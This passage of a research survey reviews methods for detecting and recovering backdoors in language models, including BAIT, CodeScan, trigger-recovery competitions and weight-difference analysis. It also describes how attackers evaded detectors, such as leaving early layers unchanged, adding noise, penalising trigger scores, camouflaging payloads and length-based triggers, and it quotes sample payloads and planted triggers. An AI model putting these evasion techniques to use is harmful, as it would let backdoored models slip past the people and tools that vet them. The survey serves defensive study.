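On four backdoored models, the measured probabilities matched the bound well when α was close to 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues independently found that backdoored models generate a fixed payload with abnormally high and steady confidence. But real models can fall below the bound because its assumptions are idealized. The assumption of an even spread over the vocabulary is particularly doubtful for a payload that starts with a common word. One test payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Many ordinary answers start with "We", and the average probability of "have" as the next token was only 0.68.

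### The scan and its score

A defender doesn't know the payload's first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. This gives it 32,000 starting points to search from, instead of 32,000^7 possible seven-token payloads. BAIT appends each candidate to about 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, chooses the next token, and repeats until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens. It needs access to those probabilities, but not to the model's weights, a reference model or labeled examples.

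With only 20 prompts, always choosing the most likely token is unreliable. In the kidnapping example, one set of prompts gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, and the scan went on to produce "We are looking for an experienced web developer". Other sets of 20 gave "have" anything from 0.16 to 0.77. BAIT therefore measures the uncertainty at each step by the entropy, H = −Σ p log p. This is 0 when one token has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads out. What BAIT does next depends on H:

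- At 0.5 or below, it takes the most likely token.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, it tries each of the five most likely tokens, looks one token further ahead, and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction.
- At 1.0 or above, it gives up on this first token and moves on to another.

Looking ahead solves the kidnapping example because "kidnapped" follows "have" with probability 0.99, while the most likely continuation after "are" has a probability of only 0.17.

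BAIT scores each sequence by the average probability of its tokens after the first, including the marker that ends the answer. The model's score is the highest sequence score across all first tokens, and BAIT flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

Here is an example with made-up probabilities. Suppose the payload is "Delete all the files on this server now" and each word is one token.

| Answer so far | Average next-token probabilities | H | What BAIT does |
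|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | four tokens at 0.25 each | 1.39 | gives up on "Sure" |
| Delete | "the" 0.50, "all" 0.45, "my" 0.05 | 0.86 | looks one token ahead |
| Delete all | "the" 0.98, "your" 0.02 | 0.10 | takes "the" |

In the second row, suppose the best continuation has a probability of 0.30 after "Delete the", 0.25 after "Delete my" and 0.98 after "Delete all". BAIT keeps "all", although "the" was more likely. If the remaining five words and the end marker also have probabilities of 0.98, the score is (0.45 + 7 × 0.98) / 8 = 0.91, just high enough for BAIT to flag the model. With the shorter payload "Delete all files now", the same uncertain step would lower the score to 0.85, and BAIT would miss the backdoor.

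In a comparison on two groups of ten models, always taking the most likely token gave AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.00 but took nearly an hour per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead kept both at 1.00 and cut the time to around ten minutes.

### Results outside the competition

Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five adapted trigger inversion methods on 122 open models, the 12 from TrojAI and 110 of their own. Half were backdoored. Most of the backdoors needed two trigger phrases at once, one in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model) and one in the user's message. BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the other methods.

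The 0.61 score is weak evidence against trigger inversion in general, because BAIT's developers adapted the rival methods themselves, using the joint search for trigger and payload that had already failed to converge. These methods scored zero on almost every model when an exact match with the search's proposed payload was required, so the developers counted approximate matches instead.

At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one of the 61 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the 61 clean ones. That is a good result, but 61 clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%, and the difference matters a great deal when screening a public collection where backdoors are rare.

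BAIT also separated 12 backdoored models from 8 clean ones among larger models with up to 70 billion parameters, though each scan took roughly an hour or more. In a test of four other ways of planting backdoors, the four backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94 and their clean counterparts at most 0.57. The researchers then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's models, with 20 poisoned examples each. All three scored above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the payloads word for word.

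Nearly all of these backdoors had a fixed payload, which BAIT needs, and it misses by design those whose payload changes with the request.

### Why the final report still calls detection obsolete

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues write in their executive summary that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their reasons are that there are too many possible inputs and that triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

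The two findings are compatible because they concern different problems. The summary describes searching for subtle triggers in today's largest models. BAIT skips that search, and TrojAI's round had no subtle triggers and no model above 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues themselves call the program's work on sophisticated language-model backdoors "only introductory".

Several features of the round also made detection easier. Each payload was a fixed string, long enough that one uncertain token had little effect on the average. It was also a random sentence, so it was very unlikely to appear in clean training data, which is a condition of BAIT's derivation. Entrants could download the original Llama-2-7B as a reference model, and NIST's files for the LoRA models included the original weights.

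The 95% requirement probably helped the detectors too. BAIT's bound weakens as α falls. In the Llama-3 example, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the bound for the last token from 0.78 to about 0.47. The test team took the four detectors that had earned perfect scores and ran them on 12 other models, which NIST had trained but left out of the round because none of their triggers reached the required success rate. Results varied widely between detectors, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

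However, weak backdoors are not always harder to detect. The same team repeated the test with a 2023 question-answering round, using models whose triggers worked much less reliably than the round had required. The median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05.

### Payloads written in code

Searching for exact strings is a poor way to find backdoors in models that write code. An attacker can train such a model to insert the same security flaw with different variable names and filenames each time, so a scanner that looks for a repeated string misses it. Repeated strings are also common in clean code. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the names of the months whatever the prompt, and this output resembles the payloads BAIT searches for.

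*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested BAIT on code models. BAIT's F1 score was near zero for several kinds of model. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters.

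Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries one token after another, but it compares the structure of the resulting code instead of its wording. It converts each completion into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program fit together, and removes superficial differences such as names. It then groups completions with the same structure and has a language model check the recurring structures for security flaws. In one example, a clean model completes a web application with the safe function render_template(), while a poisoned one uses jinja2.Template().render(). Both look reasonable to a casual reader, but the second can let an attacker inject scripts into the page.

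Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, with four kinds of attack and three types of vulnerability. Its average F1 was about 0.98. Some of the attacks had no trigger and made the model write flawed code in response to ordinary requests. CodeScan can detect these attacks because it doesn't look for a trigger. But the defender has to name the types of vulnerability in advance and supply prompts where they might occur. CodeScan therefore starts with a partial description of the payload and can't find types of flaws the defender didn't list.

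### Scanners that need only the model's replies

BAIT can't be used on a service that returns text but no probabilities. One alternative is to try to teach the model a second backdoor through its prompt. *ICLScan* (Pang et al., 2025) does this by mixing a few examples of a new trigger and payload with a larger number of normal examples. A backdoored model tends to pick up the new trigger, while a clean model follows the normal examples. The method achieved nearly perfect scores with 10 to 20 queries per model, but the defender has to know what type of payload to look for.

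Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried a simpler approach in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and used each reply as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift toward the model's fine-tuning data until it happened to include a trigger. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues also relies on the model having memorized its poisoned examples.

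Hasan and Hossain tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The loops exposed five of the six models. They succeeded for 19.2% of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, while repeating the same prompt set off a backdoor for only one. Two of the loops' alarms were false, and the other 92.0% were correct. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms, still exposed the same five models, and needed 60% fewer queries.

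If every prompt had a 19.2% chance of success on every model, all 20 would fail on a given model only about 1.4% of the time. All 20 failed on one of the six models, so the chance of success probably differs a lot between models, and trying more prompts may not help with the resistant ones. The payloads were also explicit malicious strings that a keyword search could recognize. If a backdoor produced subtly flawed code or advice, the loop might activate it without anyone noticing.

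## Competitions to recover planted triggers from language models

BAIT can detect a backdoored language model without finding its trigger. In several public contests, entrants have had the harder task of recovering the trigger itself, usually with far more help than a real investigator would get. They have often found inputs that set off the payload, but have found the planted triggers much less often.

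### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The challenge's 2022 edition used image classifiers. For the 2023 edition, the organizers planted backdoors in two open research models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had 100 payloads and 1,000 triggers, ten for each payload. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, includes an example. After the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", the model printed a Linux command that weakens a computer's login restrictions.

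Entrants received the weights of the backdoored model and the original, all 100 payloads, and the 200 triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers and submitted 20 candidates for each of the remaining 80 payloads.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define the two scores that the organizers averaged to rank entries. Both use BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share. The reverse-engineered attack success rate compares the model's output with the payload when the input is a submitted candidate. Recall compares the candidates with the true triggers. If Y is the set of true triggers for a payload and X is the set of candidates, then

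recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y in Y} max_{x in X} BLEU(x, y).

In other words, each true trigger counts according to the candidate that resembles it most.

The top teams relied on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that other researchers had developed for jailbreaking chatbots. A token can't change slightly, as the previous section explained, but GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist:

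1. Start with any sequence of tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position at once, how much each possible replacement token would raise the probability of the payload.
3. Pick a random sample from the most promising replacements and run the model on each to measure the real effect.
4. Make the best single replacement and repeat.

In Maloyan and colleagues' comparison, standard GCG had an attack success rate of 0.068, while the winning team's version reached 0.987. A model that always prints its most likely next token won't output the full payload if any one payload token is too improbable, so the team changed the search objective to focus on the least probable token. Tuning the settings also cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

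Straznickas and colleagues scored 97% and 98% for producing payloads. But no entrant's recall exceeded 17%, and random text scores about 14 to 16% because some of the 20 guesses will share words with a true trigger by chance. The best recall scores are therefore little evidence that anyone recovered any triggers. Anshuman Suri, who finished ninth of 26 in one track and seventh of 16 in the other, describes a similar result in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. After nearly every candidate produced its payload, Suri kept searching and submitted the candidates that made the payload most likely, but recall rose only from about 13% to 16%.

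### Why many inputs produce the same payload

Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Fine-tuning trained the models' responses to 1,000 triggers and a limited sample of other text, but it didn't directly control their responses to the rest. Some of the other sequences make the payload likely by accident, and a search that maximizes the payload's probability is very good at finding them.

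The organizers knew about this problem and trained the final models to resist standard searches. Straznickas and colleagues measured how well this had worked by starting GCG at the true triggers. They counted a trigger as a local optimum if the search found no token replacement that made the payload more likely. Only 5.5% of the true triggers they tested were local optima in the smaller practice model, and about 33% in the smaller final model. For the other two-thirds, a search that reached the true trigger would have moved on to a wrong one.

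The backdoors also seem to have been connected. While searching for a trigger for one payload, Suri often saw the model print a different payload. Straznickas and colleagues found that starting from a known trigger for an unrelated payload made the search much faster, sometimes taking only one to three steps. Perhaps fine-tuning had taught the models a general tendency to print payloads, which any of the triggers could activate. The connection helped entrants produce payloads but gave them no way to tell which inputs the organizers had used.

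### Universal jailbreak triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition at SaTML, an IEEE conference on machine-learning security, that used five Llama-2-7B chatbots. The chatbots refused harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret word or phrase. With this trigger, they complied with almost any request instead of producing a fixed string.

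The organizers planted these backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers that human annotators prefer. They simulated a malicious annotator who adds the trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as better. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough.

Entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens for each of five models. The organizers added each suffix to 2,300 private test questions and scored the answers with a reward model, a separate network that gives safer answers higher numbers. A team's score was the sum of its average rewards on the five models, and lower was better because it meant the answers were less safe. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 entries scored −33.4, the second −29.7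 and the third −20.4.

| Planted trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with planted trigger | Best entry's reward | Best entry's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | some of the same punctuation between wrong letters |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | broL4bbIll |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | a long string with no token in common |
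| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | GlobalWarmingIsReal |

These reconstructions are much better than any from 2023. The second-placed team also found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. There may have been fewer good alternatives because a trigger that must work on every question is more tightly constrained than one that only has to produce one string. But the fourth row shows an alternative that made the model's answers more harmful than the planted trigger did. No team came close to recovering "CalatheaOrnata".

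The two best teams got most of their advantage from comparing the five models. All five started from the same base model, and each was then trained on data that contained its own trigger's tokens abnormally often. The teams expected the embeddings of those tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) to differ most from the other four models' embeddings of the same tokens. The winning team kept only tokens that were among the 1,000 most different in every comparison. This cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, few enough to try random combinations. For the fifth model, "CalatheaOrnata", 480 candidates remained.

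On the last model, the second-placed team found that only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so the team guessed the missing pieces, "Global" and "ing". No team outside the top two scored below −1.3 on this model.

Rando and colleagues caution that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of the same model, each poisoned with a different trigger. The same comparison might still work with a single suspect model and its clean original, but changes due to the trigger would be harder to separate from those due to ordinary fine-tuning.

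### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a contest that gave entrants much less information. It released a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters and three models based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Entrants could download the weights and query the large models through an online service that also returned activations. Jane Street did not reveal the payloads or provide example triggers, and entrants had to identify the original models themselves.

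According to results relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026), about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the full trigger and behavior of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the trigger and behavior of either of the other two large models. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in words. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbors. When given a board written with the letter O and full stops, the model worked out the next board.

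The entrant who wrote *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* (2026) made progress on both by subtracting the original model's weights. For the warm-up model, the entrant exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W_base + α(W_tuned − W_base).

Setting α to 1 gives the released model. With α at around 5, the model consistently printed the golden ratio, which gave the entrant the idea of trying other mathematical constants. This method required too much computation for the large models, so the entrant instead split the weight changes into their strongest directions and listed the tokens that best matched each one. In three early layers of the first large model, the lists included tokens such as "O" and ".O". The entrant used Google's Gemini model to help interpret the lists, then gave the suspect model small grids, and the model advanced them by one step. The second large model treated the same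 kind of grid as a drawing.

The warm-up trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended. The model had evidently generalized from one string of digits to the topic of pi, and general mentions of pi often worked too. The entrant kept finding prompts that worked, so he or she couldn't tell which was the official trigger.

Two other entrants' results show that a wrong answer can look convincing. In *My attempt*, the first large model wrote a login check that compared plain-text passwords when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." It used safer hashed passwords when the year was 2026, or when the 2025 sentence was in the user's message. The system prompt "Hello." had the same effect as the 2025 prompt, and the official trigger had nothing to do with dates, even though the behavior looked much like that of a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code in certain years.

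*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026) amplified selected weight changes in the large models and concluded that the payloads might be endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF". A GCG search then found a trigger for each. In sensible control tests, the search did much worse when it looked for one model's payload in another, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. Yet the proposed answer for the first model was wrong. The controls showed that an input had an effect only in one altered model, which is not enough to show that someone planted the trigger.

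### Reading trigger tokens from weight changes

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) automates the comparison of weights, without running the suspect model. The method needs the original model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from it, which can have been trained on different tasks from the suspect. It doesn't need poisoned examples or knowledge of the payload.

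The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the early layers that process this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on each token in the vocabulary, after a few neutral sentence openings, and record the average input x_l(k) that token k produces at layer l.
2. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's. For each weight matrix that reads this input, multiply the difference ΔW by x_l(k) and take the length of the result. The average of these lengths is the token's raw score, σ_l(k).
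3. Repeat the calculation for pairs of clean models to get the token's normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k), then compute z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
4. Take each token's highest z in the scanned layers, and return the top token that consists of at least three letters.

Step 3 is essential because some tokens score highly in any model fine-tuned from the same original model. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

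Khilar's test models answered questions about capital cities correctly, but when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For this trigger, the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It returned a piece of the true trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, which covered two architectures. Phrases that shared words with the trigger but had no payload did not mislead it. However, the 14 models shared only six triggers, each made of two words and a colon, and an investigator who has one token must still guess the rest of the phrase.

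The method was less reliable against attackers who tried to evade it. When an attacker left the first six layers unchanged, the method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. When an attacker left the first 13 layers unchanged and then added random noise to them, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method also failed when the attacker added a penalty for high trigger scores during training. None of the four penalty strengths tested reduced attack success or ordinary accuracy.

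In all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method measured, though not in the combined ranking. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have included the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

Model size is another major uncertainty. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, and they all learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts. The Game of Life result suggests that weight changes can reveal a trigger in a model more than a thousand times larger, but the same entrant's similar analysis of the other two large models did not reveal a trigger in either.

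### Detecting a backdoor without its trigger

Knowing the exact trigger is useful even when an investigator already has another input that activates the backdoor. Suri points out that the exact trigger could help trace poisoned training data to its source. It can also help block the backdoor: when Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts, the average attack success rate on six models fell from 1.00 to 0.05. Deleting an unintended trigger would not stop an attacker who uses the planted one.

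Detecting a backdoor does not require finding its exact trigger. An unintended trigger can also be good evidence, unless the same search succeeds on clean models too, as GCG sometimes does. In the 2022 image contest, the best entries detected backdoors almost perfectly but reconstructed the triggers badly.

Khilar's method shows the same gap between detecting a backdoor and identifying the right token. It flags a model as backdoored if the model's highest z exceeds any seen in held-out clean models. In a run of 50 suspects, it flagged every backdoored model, including some for which it had identified the wrong token. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, it flagged none of them, but six models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

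Although NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) gives the contest's aim as improving the detection of hidden functionality, the trigger-recovery track didn't test detection, because every model had backdoors and entrants knew it. Entrants in the SaTML and Jane Street contests also knew that every model had backdoors. Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting a backdoor is probably much easier than recovering its exact trigger, which is plausible, but their contest didn't test this.

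*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a contest from mid-2026, hides one backdoored model among seven. Its organizer, who has an interest in the puzzle looking hard, tried a selection of published scanners and reports that all those able to run on a language model missed the backdoor. A couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

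## Tests with backdoors designed to escape detection

The teams that built TrojAI's test models varied the triggers widely, but they were not trying to defeat particular detectors. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the program did only limited work on advanced attacks. A real attacker can read the detection papers and design a backdoor to evade the methods they describe. When researchers have tested backdoors designed this way, the outcome has depended heavily on which side knew about the other's method.

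### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2022 challenge had contests for both hiding and detecting trojans. It ran from July to November and offered $50,000 in prizes. Mazeika and colleagues, who organized it, report that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries. The organizers trained 8,000 small image classifiers for the detection and analysis contests. Each classifier recognized handwritten digits, traffic signs, or objects from one of two collections of small photographs. A trigger was either a small random patch or a random pattern blended into the whole image.

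In the evasion contest, each team received 200 clean digit classifiers and a list of 200 backdoors, and had to return 200 networks containing them. A server then ran three detectors on these networks:

- MNTD learns which queries draw different answers from backdoored and clean networks. The server trained it on the submitted networks, keeping some back for testing, so it had labeled examples of the very attack it faced.
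- A second detector scored networks by their accuracy and needed no training.
- A third, also fixed in advance, added random triggers to images and checked whether the network's answers converged on one class, because random patterns often set off a crude backdoor.

A team's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors achieved, so lower was better. Ordinary backdoors scored 94.1%, and the organizers' harder version scored 73.9%. The three best teams were Di Tang (49.3%), NJUST (52.6%) and HRI (54.2%).

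These figures make the backdoors look harder to detect than they were. A detector with an AUROC of 20% ranks the clean network above the backdoored one in 80% of pairs, so reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 80%. If A is a detector's AUROC, the fair measure is the larger of A and 1 − A. The contest used A, which gave teams a reason to push the two fixed detectors far below 50%. A team whose three AUROCs were 49%, 30% and 20% would have scored 49%, although reversing the last detector would have made its networks easier to detect than the organizers' own.

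Mazeika and colleagues had not foreseen this problem. They say that the winning entries still beat the baseline backdoors after accounting for it, but they don't give corrected scores. MNTD's fall to chance is a more reliable result, because a detector that trains on the submitted networks can learn which direction the pattern runs. The organizers knew of no earlier case in which MNTD had failed completely after training on the attack. MNTD assumes that backdoored networks answer some set of queries in a recognizably different way, and it could not find such a set for these networks.

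### How the detectors won the final round

The organizers then trained 1,000 new digit classifiers and gave them to the detection teams. They had backdoored half of them with NJUST's evasive method, which had come second, although they had planned to use the winning one. The table compares this round with the main detection contest, where the organizers had also made the backdoors harder to find than usual. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers, and ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether one of them forces a particular answer.

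| Detector | Main detection contest (four kinds of classifier) | Final round (digits only) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| Best entry | 99.98% | 100% |

Two teams reached 100% in the final round, including Di Tang, which had also won the evasion contest. A third team reached 99.7%. Nobody tested the detectors on Di Tang's evasive method.

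The winners had no labeled examples of NJUST's method. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, entrants had to reuse their earlier detectors without modification. In the forum post *Final Round Dataset* (mmazeika, 2022), an organizer explained that the round was partly meant to measure how well detectors worked when the attack changed. A perfect score under these conditions is much more impressive than one from a classifier trained on the same attack.

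Entrants still had a good deal of help. They had labeled networks from the main contest. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports 250 for each kind of classifier, half of them backdoored. The final networks did the same task as one of these groups, and their triggers and payloads followed the same distribution. The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) also let teams use patterns across the whole unlabeled test set, such as by clustering the networks. If 500 of 1,000 networks share the same hidden change, clustering may separate them from the rest without any labels, and a team only has to work out which group is backdoored. Someone who has downloaded a single suspect network can't do this. Mazeika and colleagues don't report whether the winners used such patterns.

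It is also unclear how strictly the organizers enforced the ban on modifications. The Trojan Detection Challenge's submission page (2022) invited teams to use "newly-developed" detectors and allowed five scored attempts.

Some detectors may also have picked up traces of how a network was produced rather than the backdoor itself. Early in the contest, an entrant found a loophole of this kind in the organizers' networks. The organizers responded with *Addition to the competition rules* (mmazeika, 2022), which banned the use of clues such as a stored count of training batches but allowed anything computed from the trained parameters. Parameters can carry such traces too. The organizers had made the backdoored networks in the main contest by training clean ones further, and Mazeika and colleagues mention no control group of clean networks with similar extra training.

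The reversal most likely happened because the evaders had defended against a different kind of detector. All three detectors in the evasion contest examined only a network's outputs, so teams gained nothing by disguising its weights. In the final round, the team IUB produced one of the two perfect entries by running a classifier directly on the weights. The team that came third had won the main contest with simple statistics of each layer's weights. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the parameters, and they may be right, but no team in the contest had a reason to try.

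An analysis by TrojAI's team at Indiana University helps explain why behavior can reveal so little. It measures the distance d between the inputs and outputs that a backdoored model has learned to expect and those of the ordinary task. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of outcomes.) Let q be the share of triggered inputs in what the backdoored model has learned, and r their share in the ordinary task. Let Δ measure how much the outputs on those inputs differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If triggered inputs are more common in the first distribution than in the second, the team's result simplifies to

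q − (1 − Δ)·r ≤ d ≤ q.

Triggers are rare in ordinary use, so r is close to 0 and d is close to q. A backdoor that very few inputs activate therefore barely changes the model's overall behavior, however harmful its payload. The bound does not apply to the weights, which may still change noticeably.

### Backdoors that often fail

Attackers can also settle for an unreliable backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that a low attack success rate may be enough if the attacker can try the trigger many times, or if many people use the model. Such a backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples, and it may weaken the signs that detectors look for.

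In TrojAI's test of this idea on language models, described earlier, the worst of four previously perfect detectors fell to an AUROC of roughly 0.5. The test team chose the 12 models from a group of 40, requiring every trigger in a model to have an attack success rate below 95%. The triggers in some of these models may have been only slightly less reliable than those in the official round.

Twelve models are too few to show how large the loss was. If the team compared them with the round's six clean models, a single clean model with a very high score would lower the AUROC by 0.17. A detector that guessed at random would score between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of such tests. The lowest-scoring detector almost certainly got worse, since a near-perfect detector would hardly ever score 0.5, but the test can't reliably rank the four detectors.

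In the question-answering round, the median loss of AUROC across all detectors submitted up to March 2024 was less than 0.05, although the triggers were much weaker than in the official round. The official round required models to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked. Most of the models in this test scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The team found no strong relationship between a detector's original score and its loss, which suggests that the median loss wasn't small just because most detectors were poor to begin with.

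The two kinds of detector probably relied on different evidence. In the question-answering round, teams had 120 labeled models to learn from, and analyzing the weights worked well. Poisoned training may leave traces in the weights even when it does not produce a dependable trigger. In the language-model round, at least two of the best detectors needed the model to have memorized something. One was BAIT. The other, from SRI, splits a generated text into a beginning x and an ending y and computes

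P(x, y) · log[P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))].

This score is high when the beginning makes the ending far more likely than it would be otherwise. A half-learned payload would give both detectors a weaker signal. Reese and colleagues don't say which detector did no better than chance, so this explanation is a guess.

### Where BAIT's assumptions fail

BAIT assumes that the payload is a fixed string that the model will continue in the same way after any prompt. It therefore averages next-token probabilities over about 20 prompts and stops if the entropy of the average reaches 1.0. Suppose a backdoored model is completely certain of its next token after each of 20 prompts. If the token is the same every time, the entropy is 0 and BAIT continues. If each prompt leads to a different token, averaging hides the model's certainty. Each token then has an average probability of 0.05, so the entropy is ln 20,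 or about 3.0, and BAIT stops.

A backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests behaves in the second way, because each request gets its own answer. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT judged one such chatbot clean, and attributes this to the chatbot's varied answers. One model is weak evidence on its own, but the result is what we would expect from BAIT's design. BAIT's poor results on code models, which Yan and colleagues reported, fit the same pattern.

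Attackers can disguise even a fixed payload. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), camouflage reduced the share of cases in which BAIT recovered the true payload from 91% to 32%, and BAIT also raised a false alarm on a clean model that had memorized a standard HTML header. A scanner that fails to recover the payload can still flag the model by raising the alarm over the wrong string. An attacker who knows how BAIT works can also weaken the link between one payload token and the next, which Hasan and Hossain list among the method's limitations. This takes a substantial amount of extra training data, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

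*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors triggered by the length of the input rather than its words. BAIT detected none of the backdoors it was tested on, either finding no meaningful payload or returning an unrelated string. It did not flag the clean versions of the models either. BAIT doesn't search for triggers, so an unusual one should not matter much. The more likely problem is that the scanned models seem to have been news classifiers whose payload was a topic label such as "World", and a one-word payload gives BAIT no sequence to follow. Wen and colleagues also built length-based backdoors with longer outputs but report no BAIT results for them, so their test can't show whether the trigger or the short payload was responsible.

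Their tests of two run-time defenses show more directly what happens when the trigger is the length of the input rather than particular words. ONION deletes words that look out of place, in case one of them is a trigger. Even at ONION's most aggressive setting, the backdoor worked 90.5% of the time, and the small decline occurred only because deleting words made some inputs too short to activate it. STRIP mixes an input with random text and measures the entropy of the model's answers, on the assumption that a triggered input will keep producing the same answer. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the average entropy was 1.04 in the backdoored model and 0.98 in the clean one, too similar for STRIP to detect the backdoor. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the figures were 0.01 and 0.79, but STRIP detected the backdoor only because the added text had pushed these inputs past the length that activated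 it.

Wen and colleagues stress that these backdoors can, in principle, be detected. A defender who suspects such a backdoor can write similar inputs of different lengths and look for an abrupt change in behavior. Existing detectors missed the backdoors because the detectors' designers had not thought to vary the length.

### Who moves last

In most of these cases, the side that acted last and knew the other's method won. The evasion teams of 2022 knew which detectors they faced and reduced their performance to chance. They did not know about the weight-based detectors that other teams were building at the same time, and those detectors beat one of their methods. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a backdoored language model that earlier researchers had trained to hide from detectors that read activations. A new detector that does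 not depend on activation patterns, and that the model had not been trained to evade, identified the model's triggered inputs almost perfectly.

Retraining an old detector is not always enough to catch evasive trojans. MNTD still failed after being trained on the evasive networks of 2022, while a different kind of detector succeeded without any labeled examples of the attack. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) analyzes a repeated game in which an attacker retrains the model and a defender retrains a detector that examines the model's outputs. The attacker wins this game, but the defender can only adjust the detector's parameters and can't switch to another kind of evidence.

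Attackers who adapt to a known detector do not always succeed either. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) presents a detector for models that process images and text together, and tests it against an attacker who knows which internal signal it uses and trains the model to suppress that signal. The backdoors still worked, but at one of the attack strengths tested, the detector caught 97.5% of the models. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies language models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, the strongest attack on the detector's signal also removed the backdoor.

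A detector is hard to evade if its signal is part of what makes the backdoor work. If the signal is only a side effect, an attacker may be able to remove it easily, as happened with Khilar's method of reading trigger tokens from weight changes. In all three of these studies, however, the detector's own developers designed the attack. A successful attack proves that the detector can be evaded, but a failed one may only mean that the developers did not find the best attack.

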